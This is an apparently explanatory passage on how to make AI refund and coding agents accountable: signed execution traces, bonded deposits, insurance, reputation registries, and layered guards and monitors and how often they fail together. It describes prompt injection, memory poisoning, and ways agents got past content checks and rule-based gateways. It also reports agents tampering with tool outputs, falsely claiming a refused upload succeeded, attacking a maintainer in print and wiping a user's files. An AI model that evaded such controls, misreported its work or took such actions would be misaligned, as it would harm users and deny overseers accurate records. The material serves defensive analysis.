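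Outside records matter most when a provider's deposit or an insurance claim depends on whether a promise was kept. Suppose the agent provider promises that a person approves every refund above $200. Zhao and colleagues show that such a promise is easier to disprove than to confirm. One $300 refund on the processor's statement disproves it if a complete approval log has no matching entry. To confirm it, an auditor must match every refund above $200 on the statement to an approval that the agent couldn't have written itself. If the approval log for one afternoon is missing, the auditor can't confirm the promise for any period that includes that afternoon's large refunds.

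## Using deposits and reputation to make failures costly

An agent provider forfeits its deposit if somebody shows that it broke a promise. The deposit is meant to influence the people who run the provider, because they decide how much testing to pay for, which permissions to grant and when to release an update. The model inside the refund agent owns no money, so a fine changes its behaviour only if people retrain, restrict or replace it in response.

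Providers often stand to lose little today when their agents fail. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Suppose the retailer pays its agent provider $2,000 a month (an invented figure) under similar terms. It could recover at most $24,000 of the $800,000 it lost in the bad weekend, and it might have to prove its claim from records the provider holds.

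### A promise with money behind it

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a scheme that pays out without the provider's consent. It uses a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that holds money and releases it according to fixed rules. Suppose the refund agent's provider promises that a person approves every refund above $200. The scheme would work as follows (the dollar figures are invented).

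1. **Promise.** The provider writes the promise as a rule that software can check against an execution trace: an approval of that exact refund must come before every refund above $200. It sets a payout of $5,000. The smart contract stores the payout and a hash of the rule, so the provider can't quietly weaken either.
2. **Deposit.** The provider pays $50,000 into the contract. The scheme requires only enough for one payout.
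3. **Signed trace.** Software in the harness records each tool call and approval. After every record, it sends the retailer a signed fingerprint of the trace so far, and it posts further fingerprints on the blockchain from time to time. The trace itself stays with the provider because it may contain private data.
4. **Challenge.** The retailer finds a $300 refund that nobody approved. It files a challenge and posts a $100 bond, which discourages baseless claims. The contract sets aside $5,000.
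5. **Verification.** The provider has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and runs the rule.
6. **Payout.** If the agent broke the rule, the contract pays the retailer $5,000 and returns its bond. Otherwise, the $5,000 goes back into the deposit and the provider receives the bond.

The retailer also wins if the trace is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, so the provider has a strong reason to keep good records. A payout therefore doesn't prove the agent misbehaved, because the provider may have lost a file.

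The researchers filed 16 staged challenges on a live blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action from its records before posting any fingerprint of it. The verifier caught the deletion when the user had kept the signed fingerprint, but ruled for the provider when the user had not kept it. Filing a challenge cost about half a cent in fees.

### How many violations the verifier can prove

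Hua and colleagues tested the scheme on AgentDojo, τ³-bench and ClawsBench. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and in ClawsBench they do office tasks. The researchers first used the records each benchmark normally keeps. They then changed the harness for τ³-bench and ClawsBench to record more. The second total includes AgentDojo's original results again.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with better records | False alarms with better records |
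|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | Not retested | 7 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | Not retested | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

With the original records, the overall false-alarm rate was 6.7%.

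AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violating runs, so the totals mostly reflect its results. Its attacks usually send money or data to a stranger, which a list of permitted recipients catches easily. The refund agent's work is much closer to the tasks in τ³-bench, where the scheme caught only 18% of violating runs with the original records and 60% with the better records.

Most of the improvement came from recording consent properly. In the original τ³-bench, a customer agrees to a change in ordinary conversation, and a fixed rule can't reliably determine whether "that sounds fine" covers the change the agent then makes. The researchers added a tool that lets the customer approve or reject one exact action and stores the answer as data. In 81 of the runs that the scheme still missed, detecting the violation would have required checking whether what the agent told the customer came from the customer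 or the agent's tools, or whether the agent had made it up.

The labels behind these figures are imperfect too. Three language models voted on whether each τ³-bench and ClawsBench run broke a policy, and people then checked 30 runs from each benchmark. They agreed with the vote on 27 of the 30 τ³-bench runs. On ClawsBench, they found five violations, and the models had flagged only one of them. The ClawsBench row therefore shows very little.

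False alarms are expensive because the contract pays out on them automatically. In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The rule flagged the email because her address wasn't on the structured list of recipients. At a false-alarm rate of 7.4%, a provider would make 74 undeserved payouts in 1,000 harmless sessions if users claimed every time, costing $370,000 at $5,000 each. The measured rates come from whole sets of promises checked together, whereas a sensible provider would back only a few promises that it had tested thoroughly.

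### What the scheme cannot settle

The verifier can apply only objective rules, such as "never refund more than $500", and not subjective ones, such as "never be rude to a customer". Hua and colleagues reviewed nine real incidents. In one, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and none of their rules could be used to judge it. Their rules work much better for payments. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and it sent tokens worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate. A cap on each payment would have made that a provable violation.

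A rule is also limited by what the tool call shows. One coding agent ran a command that wiped most of a user's home directory. The scheme could check whether the user had approved that command, but not which files it would delete.

The retailer has to trust the verifier to be honest and prompt, and the provider to have installed the recording software correctly. Hua and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic proof could eventually replace the trusted verifier, but the harness's records would still have to be true.

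The provider can also drain its own deposit. If it knows a reliable way to make the agent break a promise, it can open sessions under another name, trigger violations and collect the payouts before real users file claims. Anyone can see on the blockchain that the deposit is gone, so the researchers argue that the provider can do this only once and loses its reputation. The threat of losing its reputation is a weak safeguard if the provider can easily start again under a new name.

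### When a deposit deters carelessness

Suppose carelessness saves the provider an amount G for each violation that results. Let q be the chance that somebody proves the violation, and P the payment the provider then loses. A provider that considers only its expected costs will take care if

q × P > G, so P > G / q

If q is 63.6%, the payment must exceed 1.57 times the gain. But the 63.6% assumes that everyone with a valid claim files one. If only half do, q falls to 31.8% and the payment must exceed 3.14 times the gain. In that second case, if skipping human approvals saves the provider $1,000 per violation (an invented figure), the payment must exceed about $3,140.

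As an illustration, using the average τ³-bench results and assuming half of users file, the payment would have to exceed about $11,200 with the original records and $3,300 with the better ones. Improving the records would therefore do as much for deterrence as more than tripling the payment.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a careful provider also loses money to them. If f is the chance of an undeserved payout in a session without a violation, care saves only the difference:

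(q − f) × P > G

With f at 6.7% and everybody filing, the payment must exceed 1.76 times the gain rather than 1.57.

The size of the whole deposit also matters. A provider with $50,000 in the contract can lose ten payouts of $5,000, after which further violations cost it nothing unless it tops up the deposit. If carelessness saves it $80,000 a year, the deposit won't deter it, however large each payout is.

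A large payout creates a different problem, because a retailer that lost $300 and can collect $5,000 has a reason to provoke violations. Hua and colleagues treat provoked violations as valid claims because they think an agent should keep to its rules whatever a user tells it. The contract could instead pay the retailer its actual loss and send the rest to a third party. This would reduce the temptation but also give the retailer less reason to look for violations.

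Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, give a similar condition for deterrence:

S + V > G

Here S is the agent's own stake and V is the value of the future business it would lose. Their formula has no q because it assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that users file every valid claim. If proof is uncertain, and customers leave only when somebody proves a violation, the condition becomes q × (S + V) > G. Their "agent" is a rational player that wants to keep its money, which describes the company behind the refund agent better than the AI model inside it.

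Hu and Chen consider when pursuing a refused claim is worthwhile for a user. For a loss L, a bond B that the other side forfeits and a verifier's fee F, their condition is 2L + B > F. This seems to count the compensation twice, since winning only restores the L that the user lost, so L + B > F looks more accurate. The difference matters for small claims. With a $60 loss, a $20 bond and a $100 fee, the user should pursue the claim under their condition, but would do better to drop it. A low fee may therefore deter a provider more effectively than a high payout, because users would take more violations to the verifier.

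### Other ways to arrange the money

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes repairing the damage first and using the provider's money only for what remains. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the fee for an agent's work from the money a user entrusts to the agent. The table compares these designs with the two already described.

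| Design | Whose money is at risk | What happens after a failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | The provider's | A proven violation earns a fixed payout | Benchmark runs and staged claims |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The provider's or a guarantor's | Repair comes first, then payment for the remaining loss up to a cap | Mostly synthetic tests |
| Hu and Chen | An insurer's, plus a smaller stake from the provider | The insurer pays, or a verifier settles the dispute | Theory only |
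| *Quantifying Trust* | An underwriter's, plus the provider's collateral | The user gets the fee back, and the underwriter repays the entrusted money | Simulation |

#### Repair before payment

Suppose the refund agent wrongly alters 500 orders and a backup restores 480 of them. Under the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the bond would pay for the other 20 by a formula agreed in advance, such as an illustrative $10 an order. This payment matches the loss more closely than a fixed payout does. But the design excludes leaked data, reputational damage and transfers that nobody can reverse. It would not cover an email that sends customers' records to a stranger, and it probably would not cover a refund that a thief has already withdrawn.

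In a synthetic database test, the design cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local repair alone. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Bond payments accounted for less than half of that reduction (1,198 units), and the other 1,332 units came from actions the system blocked.

An ordinary escrow account, in which a third party holds the money, reduced losses by exactly the same amount when it used the same payout rule. The blockchain itself therefore didn't reduce losses. Its advantage is that no company can refuse to release the money, which matters only if the retailer and the provider can't agree on a third party they both trust.

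When the evidence is clear, the contract pays a claim unless somebody disputes it within a set period. Anyone who disputes a claim must post a bond and risks losing it. If both sides' bonds are $100 and checking a claim costs $20, disputing it is worthwhile only for someone at least 60% sure that it is false. In the synthetic tests, losses rose about fivefold when claims were inflated and nobody checked them.

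In the tests, a bond of ten times the maximum payout was enough to cover up to eight failures at once, but not sixteen.

#### Escrow for fees, underwriting for entrusted money

Escrow works well when the most a customer can lose is the fee. If an agent writes a poor report, the customer gets the fee back. But the refund agent can spend the retailer's money before anyone checks the result, and returning a $2,000 monthly fee would hardly help after the bad weekend. For such jobs, *Quantifying Trust* adds an underwriter, who charges a premium, may demand collateral from the provider and repays the user after a covered failure.

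The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs in which providers failed 15% of the time on average. When the premium equalled the underwriter's expected loss, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished 1,412 units in debt. When the premium was twice the expected loss, users' losses fell by only 24%, because far fewer of them bought cover. An underwriter who charges the expected loss should break even on average if the risk estimates are accurate, so the debt was probably bad luck in a single simulation.

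### Why a deposit is not insurance

Verifiable agent insurance relies on a deposit of the provider's own money. It isn't insurance in the usual sense, where an insurer can pay one policyholder's loss from everyone's premiums.

In the earlier example, deposits would tie up far more money than insurance. Providers would have to lock up $500 million in total to cover the bad weekend with a $500,000 deposit for each of the 1,000 retailers. An insurer with $17 million could pay a year's claims in more than 99 years out of 100, provided that the retailers' bad weekends are independent of one another.

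Pooling also weakens the deterrent. In Hu and Chen's design, the insurer posts most of the stake and loses it when the agent misbehaves. The provider loses only its own smaller stake, and perhaps some future business or access to affordable cover. Hu and Chen expect insurers to protect themselves by vetting agents and reading their private logs, which is plausible, but they have no data on whether insurers would do this well.

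The provider's deposit could therefore pay for the refund agent's ordinary broken promises and perhaps the retailer's $10,000 deductible, and the insurance policy could pay for the bad weekend. Before counting the deposit when setting the premium, the insurer should find out whether the money belongs to the provider, how many other customers can claim on it and how soon the provider can withdraw it. In the scheme by Hua and colleagues, a provider can withdraw its money thirty days after retiring a promise if no claim is open, so the deposit could easily be gone before a one-year policy ends.

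### Reputation and disposable identities

The prospect of losing future customers may deter a provider more than a modest deposit does. This deterrent works only if customers have reliable information about the provider's record and the provider cannot escape that record. Public registries of agents do not currently provide such reliable information.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every agent registration and rating under the ERC-8004 standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

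| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

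The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. Unrelated people may fund their accounts from the same exchange, so a shared source does not prove coordination. But the largest groups also rated many agents in turn with the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

Manipulating ratings costs so little because anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it without having used it. An owner can get around this restriction by rating from another account. The registry also accepts extreme values and can include them in an agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

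Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, tying each rating to a real payment, and limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source. They have not tested these changes. For now, an insurer should give no credit for a high ERC-8004 score.

Even honest ratings may not deter a provider that can abandon its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either serve its customers honestly or take their money and start again. A good reputation brings the agent more business, which makes the reputation worth more to keep. But customers also entrust the agent with more money, so there is more to steal.

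In the model, an honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar it handles. A dishonest one can take a share θ of each dollar, but it loses its stake and pays a cost K to rebuild under a new name. If v is the most business a reputation can attract, and locking up a dollar of stake costs a per period, the stake per dollar handled must be at least

(θ − f − K/v) / (1 − a)

to remove the immediate temptation. Suppose an agent handles $100,000, could steal half of it, earns a 5% fee and would need $5,000 to start again, and that locking up money costs 2% (all invented). The stake must then be at least (0.50 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 0.98, or about 41% of the money it handles. If a new identity cost $30,000, the figure would fall to about 15%.

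The formula leaves out the future business a cheat would lose, which lowers the stake needed, and the cost of honest work, which raises it. A stake also makes honesty less profitable. In the example, locking up $41,000 would cost the agent about $800 of its $5,000 in fees. Gatta and colleagues point out that this can affect how much effort an honest agent makes, so a higher stake doesn't always mean better service.

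The refund agent's provider is a company with a contract, a bank account and an address, so it can't disappear as easily as the owner of an anonymous blockchain account. The retailer can sue it, and other retailers can learn what happened. But a shell company set up to run one agent may be almost as easy to abandon as a blockchain account, so an insurer should check which legal entity signed the contract and whether it has any assets.

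If no dependable party backs an agent, its counterparties can still limit what they entrust to it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes setting an agent's budget by its worst result across three kinds of adversarial test, and reducing the budget as those results age. Baxi proves that this limits the agent's financial exposure, but the proof depends mainly on the budget ceiling, which would limit exposure even if the tests measured nothing useful.

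## Combining the controls and measuring what each one adds

A deposit pays out only if someone can prove what the agent did, so it is worth little without trustworthy records. Other controls depend on one another in similar ways. An insurer that credits each control separately may credit some that can't work because the controls they depend on are missing.

### What each control needs from the others

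The results of an attack test apply only to the version of the agent tested. The signed list from the inspection lets an insurer check that the retailer is still running that version. Lotfi and colleagues describe postmark-mcp, an email package that behaved properly for fifteen releases. Then someone added a single line that copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. An accurate test of the fifteenth release would not have helped a company that installed the sixteenth.

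The model can also change without the agent provider's knowledge. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) asked for Claude Opus 5 to judge 112 batches of agents' actions, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had answered. Versions can differ a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, although Yang also delivered the tasks differently in the two runs. The harness should therefore record which model answered each call.

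Records can show which agent was responsible only if that agent has its own identity, and identity is easily lost when agents pass work to one another. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), the leading protocol for this, an agent can identify only its immediate caller. If a customer's assistant calls a shopping agent, which then asks the refund agent for a refund, the refund agent's trace would include the shopping agent but not the customer. Lotfi and colleagues point out that existing standards can carry the whole chain of identities, but the protocols make these standards optional.

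Deposits need records of everything the agent does. In the scheme by Hua and colleagues, a broken promise leaves no evidence if the refund agent hands the work to a second agent whose actions nobody records. Tampering is also a realistic worry, because METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Hua and colleagues cite, found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed.

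A monitor needs a written statement of what the agent may do. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested a guard that uses a language model to decide whether to allow actions. The guard judged all 20 test scenarios correctly when it had explicit rules and a table of risky combinations, but only 15 when it had neither. Twenty scenarios are very few, but the result makes sense, because a guard can't recognise a forbidden refund without the returns policy. Lotfi and colleagues note that most agent benchmarks don't state a policy at all, so a monitor's score on them is weak evidence that it could enforce the retailer's policy.

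Putting rules in the model's instructions isn't enough to protect an agent. In *AIRGuard* (2026), this cut the attack success rate from 22% to 17%. A separate guard that checked each tool call cut it to 4%, but the share of useful work completed fell from 86% to 75%.

The policy engine cannot prevent every kind of harm, so other controls must cover what it misses. Uchibeke contrasts it with a sandbox, which confines an agent's programs to an isolated part of a machine. A sandbox would stop the photograph skill's script from reading the retailer's other files, but it would allow an undeserved $499 refund through the ordinary payment tool. The policy engine can block the refund but cannot monitor what the script does once it is running.

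The table shows what the retailer would lose by removing each control.

| Control removed | What goes wrong directly | Which other controls suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Static assessment | The agent keeps permissions nobody knows about | Tests may describe the wrong version, and the policy engine may lack rules for some tools |
| Adversarial testing | The first real attacker finds the weaknesses | Nobody knows whether the limits and the monitor withstand someone trying to beat them |
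| Authentication | A thief can pose as the agent | Limits don't attach to a particular agent, and records can't name a culprit |
| Authorisation | Only the model's judgement restrains a refund | The monitor must catch every bad payment, with nothing to cap the loss |
| Monitoring | The bad weekend lasts until somebody looks | Weaknesses that appear in use never reach the next inspection or test |
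| Execution trace | Nobody can reconstruct a failure | The monitor can't see harmful sequences, and deposits have nothing to pay on |
| Deposit | The provider loses little by breaking a promise | None |

### An order of adoption

These dependencies suggest an order in which to adopt the controls.

1. Inspect the agent, remove the permissions it doesn't need and write down what it may do. Zhang and colleagues also put inspection first.
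2. Give the agent its own identity and enforce the written limits in ordinary software. A $500 ceiling and a daily cap are cheap, and they still limit losses when a test or a monitor has missed something.
3. Start keeping the execution trace, with copies outside the harness, and connect the monitor to it.
4. Attack the complete system with the limits and the monitor switched on. If the provider changes anything as a result, it should update the signed list and test again.
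5. Let the agent serve a small share of customers while people review most refunds. Their findings show how common bad refunds are, which the retailer needs to know to set the alarm threshold.
6. Add a deposit once the records show how often the provider would have paid out, including for false alarms.

An attack test run right after the inspection is still useful because it may reveal which limits the agent needs. But the attacks' success rate was measured on an agent without those limits, so an insurer shouldn't use it to price coverage for the finished system.

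The deposit comes last because it depends on nearly all the other controls, and none of them depend on it. A retailer that can afford only some of the controls should start at the top of the list. The agent must go through the steps again from the beginning whenever it gets a new tool or model version, but if only a refund limit has changed, the inspector won't need to rescan every skill.

### Removing one check at a time

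Researchers can measure a control's contribution by removing it and rerunning the same attacks, a method called ablation. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes software that checks agents' tool calls. The software blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu then made 16 copies of it, each with one check deleted.

Six attacks succeeded without the check that a request matches a grant of authority. Removing the audit log let no attacks through, but it removed the evidence of what had happened, so an insurer that counted only blocked attacks would see no value in the log.

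Seven of the 16 deletions, including that of the log, let no extra attack through. But for six of those seven, a test aimed at the missing check gave a different result. For example, without the approval check, the software carried out a change that should have waited for approval, a weakness that none of the 18 attacks had tested.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) reports a neater result for agents on high-performance computers. Its system used four specialised checks to detect four kinds of attack, and disabling any one check let only the matching attack through, reducing detection from 100% to 75%. Because the test used one attack for each check, this result was almost inevitable and provides little evidence of how real attacks would divide among the checks.

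### The *Controlled Autonomy* study

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, added several controls in turn to the same stream of requests and measured the benefits and false denials. In their design, the agent only proposes actions. Separate software carries out a request x only if it passes four checks:

Execute(x) if and only if A(x) and P(x) and V(x) and R(x) ≤ τ

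- A(x) means that the request carries a valid signed credential.
- P(x) means that the request obeys four fixed rules. The tool must be on the list for the requester's role, only an administrator may use restricted data, and a delegated request needs a trust score of at least 0.65. The data must also belong to the requester's own tenant, meaning one customer organisation on a system that several share.
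- V(x) means that attestation shows the expected software on the machine that will do the work.
- R(x) is a risk score from 0 to 100, which must not exceed the threshold τ. The researchers normally set τ at 75.

With t for the trust score, from 0 to 1, the risk score is

R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 20 × (1 − t)

Suppose, using invented scores, that a poisoned delivery note gives a refund request the maximum prompt risk of 100. The user risk is 30, the compliance risk is 50 and the trust score is 0.9. The total is 35 + 7.5 + 10 + 2 = 54.5, so the request passes. Even complete certainty that the text contains an attack adds only 35 points, less than half of the total needed to block the request.

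#### What each layer added

The researchers generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks of eight kinds and 907 were harmless. The correct decision was to approve 555 of the harmless requests and deny the other 352, which broke an access rule without bad intent. The researchers ran every request through six configurations, then repeated the experiment on ten such sets. The table gives the averages.

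| Configuration | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access rules | 70.5% | 0% |
| Role-based rules and the tenant rule | 74.3% | 0% |
| All four policy rules and the risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| The same, with credential checks | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| The same policy, with attestation checks instead | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| Everything, with a signed record of each decision | 77.5% | 4.3% |

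More than half of the improvement from 70.5% to 77.5% comes from the tenant rule, which caused no false denials. The rule is ordinary access control. An agent provider that serves several retailers from one system needs it to stop one retailer's refund agent from reading another's orders.

The rest of the policy layer prevented about 2.3% more of the attacks and caused all of the false denials. At a false denial rate of 4.3%, it would wrongly deny about 4,300 of the refund agent's actions a year. The rate might be lower in practice, because 20 of the 26 false denials in the main set came from the trust rule for delegated requests, and most of the retailer's customers write to the agent themselves.

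Credential and attestation checks each added only 0.8 percentage points, and in the main experiment they caught the same attacks. Every request with a bad credential also came from a machine with altered software, so either check was enough. The researchers then assigned the two faults independently. Over ten sets, 92 requests with at least one fault passed the policy rules. Credential checks caught 61, attestation checks caught 58, and the two together caught all 92. Neither check could replace the other, because 34 requests had only a bad credential and 31 had only altered software.

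The perfect combined score is less impressive than it sounds, because all 92 requests had at least one of the two faults. The prototype would accept a request from a thief with a stolen signing key, since that request would have neither fault. It would also accept an exact copy of an earlier valid request, because it keeps no record of past requests.

#### Which attacks survived

Results varied enormously by type of attack. These figures come from the main set of 2,000 requests.

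| Attack | Succeeded with role-based rules only | Succeeded with everything switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 0% | 0% |
| Access to another tenant's data | 58.2% | 0% |
| Compromised credential | 8.9% | 0% |
| Data theft | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Tool abuse | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Prompt injection | 49.0% | 46.6% |
| Conflicting policies | 58.4% | 48.1% |
| Memory poisoning | 64.1% | 57.9% |

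Memory poisoning means planting false information in what an agent stores for later use. A thief might get the refund agent to save a note that a certain customer never needs to send photographs. When the agent acts on the note a week later, its request uses a permitted tool on a permitted order, so the rules allow it. The rules also allowed every attack that survived in the study. Only the risk score could have stopped those attacks, but just 2.7% of all attacks scored above 75.

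The pattern in these results should carry over to other systems: rules about who is asking, for which tool and for whose data stop attacks that break those rules, but do almost nothing about harmful content in an otherwise proper request. The percentages aren't estimates of how often such attacks succeed in the world, because the researchers designed the attacks, the rules and the baseline themselves, and the user-risk part of the score was a random number.

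#### The price of a lower threshold

Lowering τ blocks more attacks and more legitimate requests, as this table for the policy layer shows.

| Threshold τ | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks and denied 77 more legitimate requests. Ali and colleagues conclude that an operator should choose a lower threshold if a successful attack costs it more than about 0.84 times as much as a wrongly denied request.

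That ratio of legitimate requests denied to attacks stopped holds only where attacks outnumber legitimate requests by about two to one, as they did in the experiment. Only 100 of the refund agent's 100,000 actions a year are harmful. If those resembled the study's attacks, lowering the threshold by the same amount would stop about eight more of them and deny roughly 13,900 more legitimate actions, or about 1,650 for each harmful one stopped. At $200 per mistake, no retailer would accept that. A lower threshold could still make sense for a few dangerous actions, such as changing the address on an order.

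#### The AgentDojo test

Ali and colleagues also tested a simpler gateway, with two rules, on AgentDojo, the benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals. The first rule allowed money, messages and invitations to go only to destinations that the user had named or that appeared in the organisation's directory. The second required a matching word in the user's request for high-risk actions, such as deleting a file or changing a password.

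The researchers replayed the tool calls that AgentDojo lists as the correct way to reach each goal, rather than running a live model. They could judge 588 of the 949 pairs, because most of the other 361 had no listed calls to replay. The gateway blocked the attacker in 523 pairs, which is 88.9% of those judged and 55% of the total. It allowed every necessary call in 91 of the 97 user tasks.

It blocked over 99% of the replayable attacks in the simulated bank and office, 75% in Slack and 66% in the travel agency. In Slack, an attacker could send a phishing link to a real colleague listed in the directory. In the travel agency, an attacker might want a favourable hotel review, which has no suspicious destination. Five of the six tasks it disrupted were in Slack, where the agent had to invite someone whose email address appeared only on a web page.

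A replay assumes that the agent obeys the attacker completely. This makes it a hard test in one respect, because many models would ignore the planted text. But a replay can't show whether a live agent would try another route to the same goal after a refusal, as it may. It also can't show that the 91 user tasks would succeed, only that the gateway wouldn't block them.

The checks took about a tenth of a millisecond with everything switched on, excluding network time. The prototype only simulated isolation within a single program, so its results are not evidence of whether isolation contains damage.

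### When one control undoes another

Adding a control can reopen a route of attack that another control had closed. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a report to an approved service. The attacker planted text instructing the agent to, for example, change a protected file or include a secret in the upload. The researchers ran a pilot and a larger experiment, repeating every task twice in each set-up.

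| Set-up | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Legitimate runs completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Legitimate runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard that checks tool calls | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and a delivery service | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
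| The same, with a check on contents | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox blocked every attack, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. To restore the uploads, the researchers added a service outside the sandbox that delivered any request the guard had approved. The guard checked each request's destination but not its contents, so the service also delivered requests that contained secrets.

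A content check then searched for complete lines from the file of secrets. In the larger experiment, the agent got past it by sending a secret value without the label that preceded it in the file. A stricter rule allowed only a few exact messages. It stopped both attacks in a follow-up test, but it also rejected both legitimate reports because they marked a line break differently from the allowed messages. When the researchers allowed for such differences, both reports got through and both attacks still failed.

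These experiments were small and used a single model, and the follow-up had only four runs with the final rule. But they demonstrate a weakness that the refund agent also has. Its email limit checks only that a message goes to the address on the order, so a message containing another customer's details would pass. To prevent this leak, the retailer could have the harness fill in a fixed template from the order and let the agent choose only which template to send, though replies to customers would be stiffer.

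After each of the four refusals under the strict rule, the agent falsely said it had published the report. Singh and Srinivasa detected this by measuring what had arrived at the destination.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose the retailer has three layers of defence, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same attack with probability

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

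Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a trick that fools every language model. These attacks make up 2% of the total and always get through. Each layer misses a further 8% for reasons of its own, so the chance that all three miss is

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08 / 0.98)³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%

The combined miss rate is about twenty times higher, although each layer performs as well as before when tested alone. If dishonest customers made 2,000 attempts a year and each success cost $300 (invented figures), an insurer that assumed independence would expect two successes and a $600 loss. A better estimate would be 41 successes and a $12,300 loss.

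More layers hardly help once the common cause dominates.

| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Halving it from a fifth to a tenth would cut the three-layer miss rate to about 1.1%, a far larger reduction than adding a fourth layer of the same kind would achieve. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the methods across layers for this reason, but their evidence is two case studies, which can't show how much variety helps.

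### How often real defences fail together

Yang measured how much each layer of checks on agents' actions adds, using a test set of 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed separately | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
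| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges shared about half their misses. Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that a set is worth:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 2.1.

Using a second judge from a different company didn't solve the problem. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model together provided the equivalent of only about 1.3 layers. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) also warns that models from different providers make correlated errors, and that judges are especially prone to accept long wrong answers. The errors may overlap partly because some dangerous actions are hard for any model to recognise. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains ranged from 32% to 62%, depending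 on the method.

A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added. Yang added patterns for cloud systems to the fixed rules, which reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting actions referred to a person as misses). The new patterns caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed, so an insurer that rewarded the lower miss rate would be paying for no reduction in risk.

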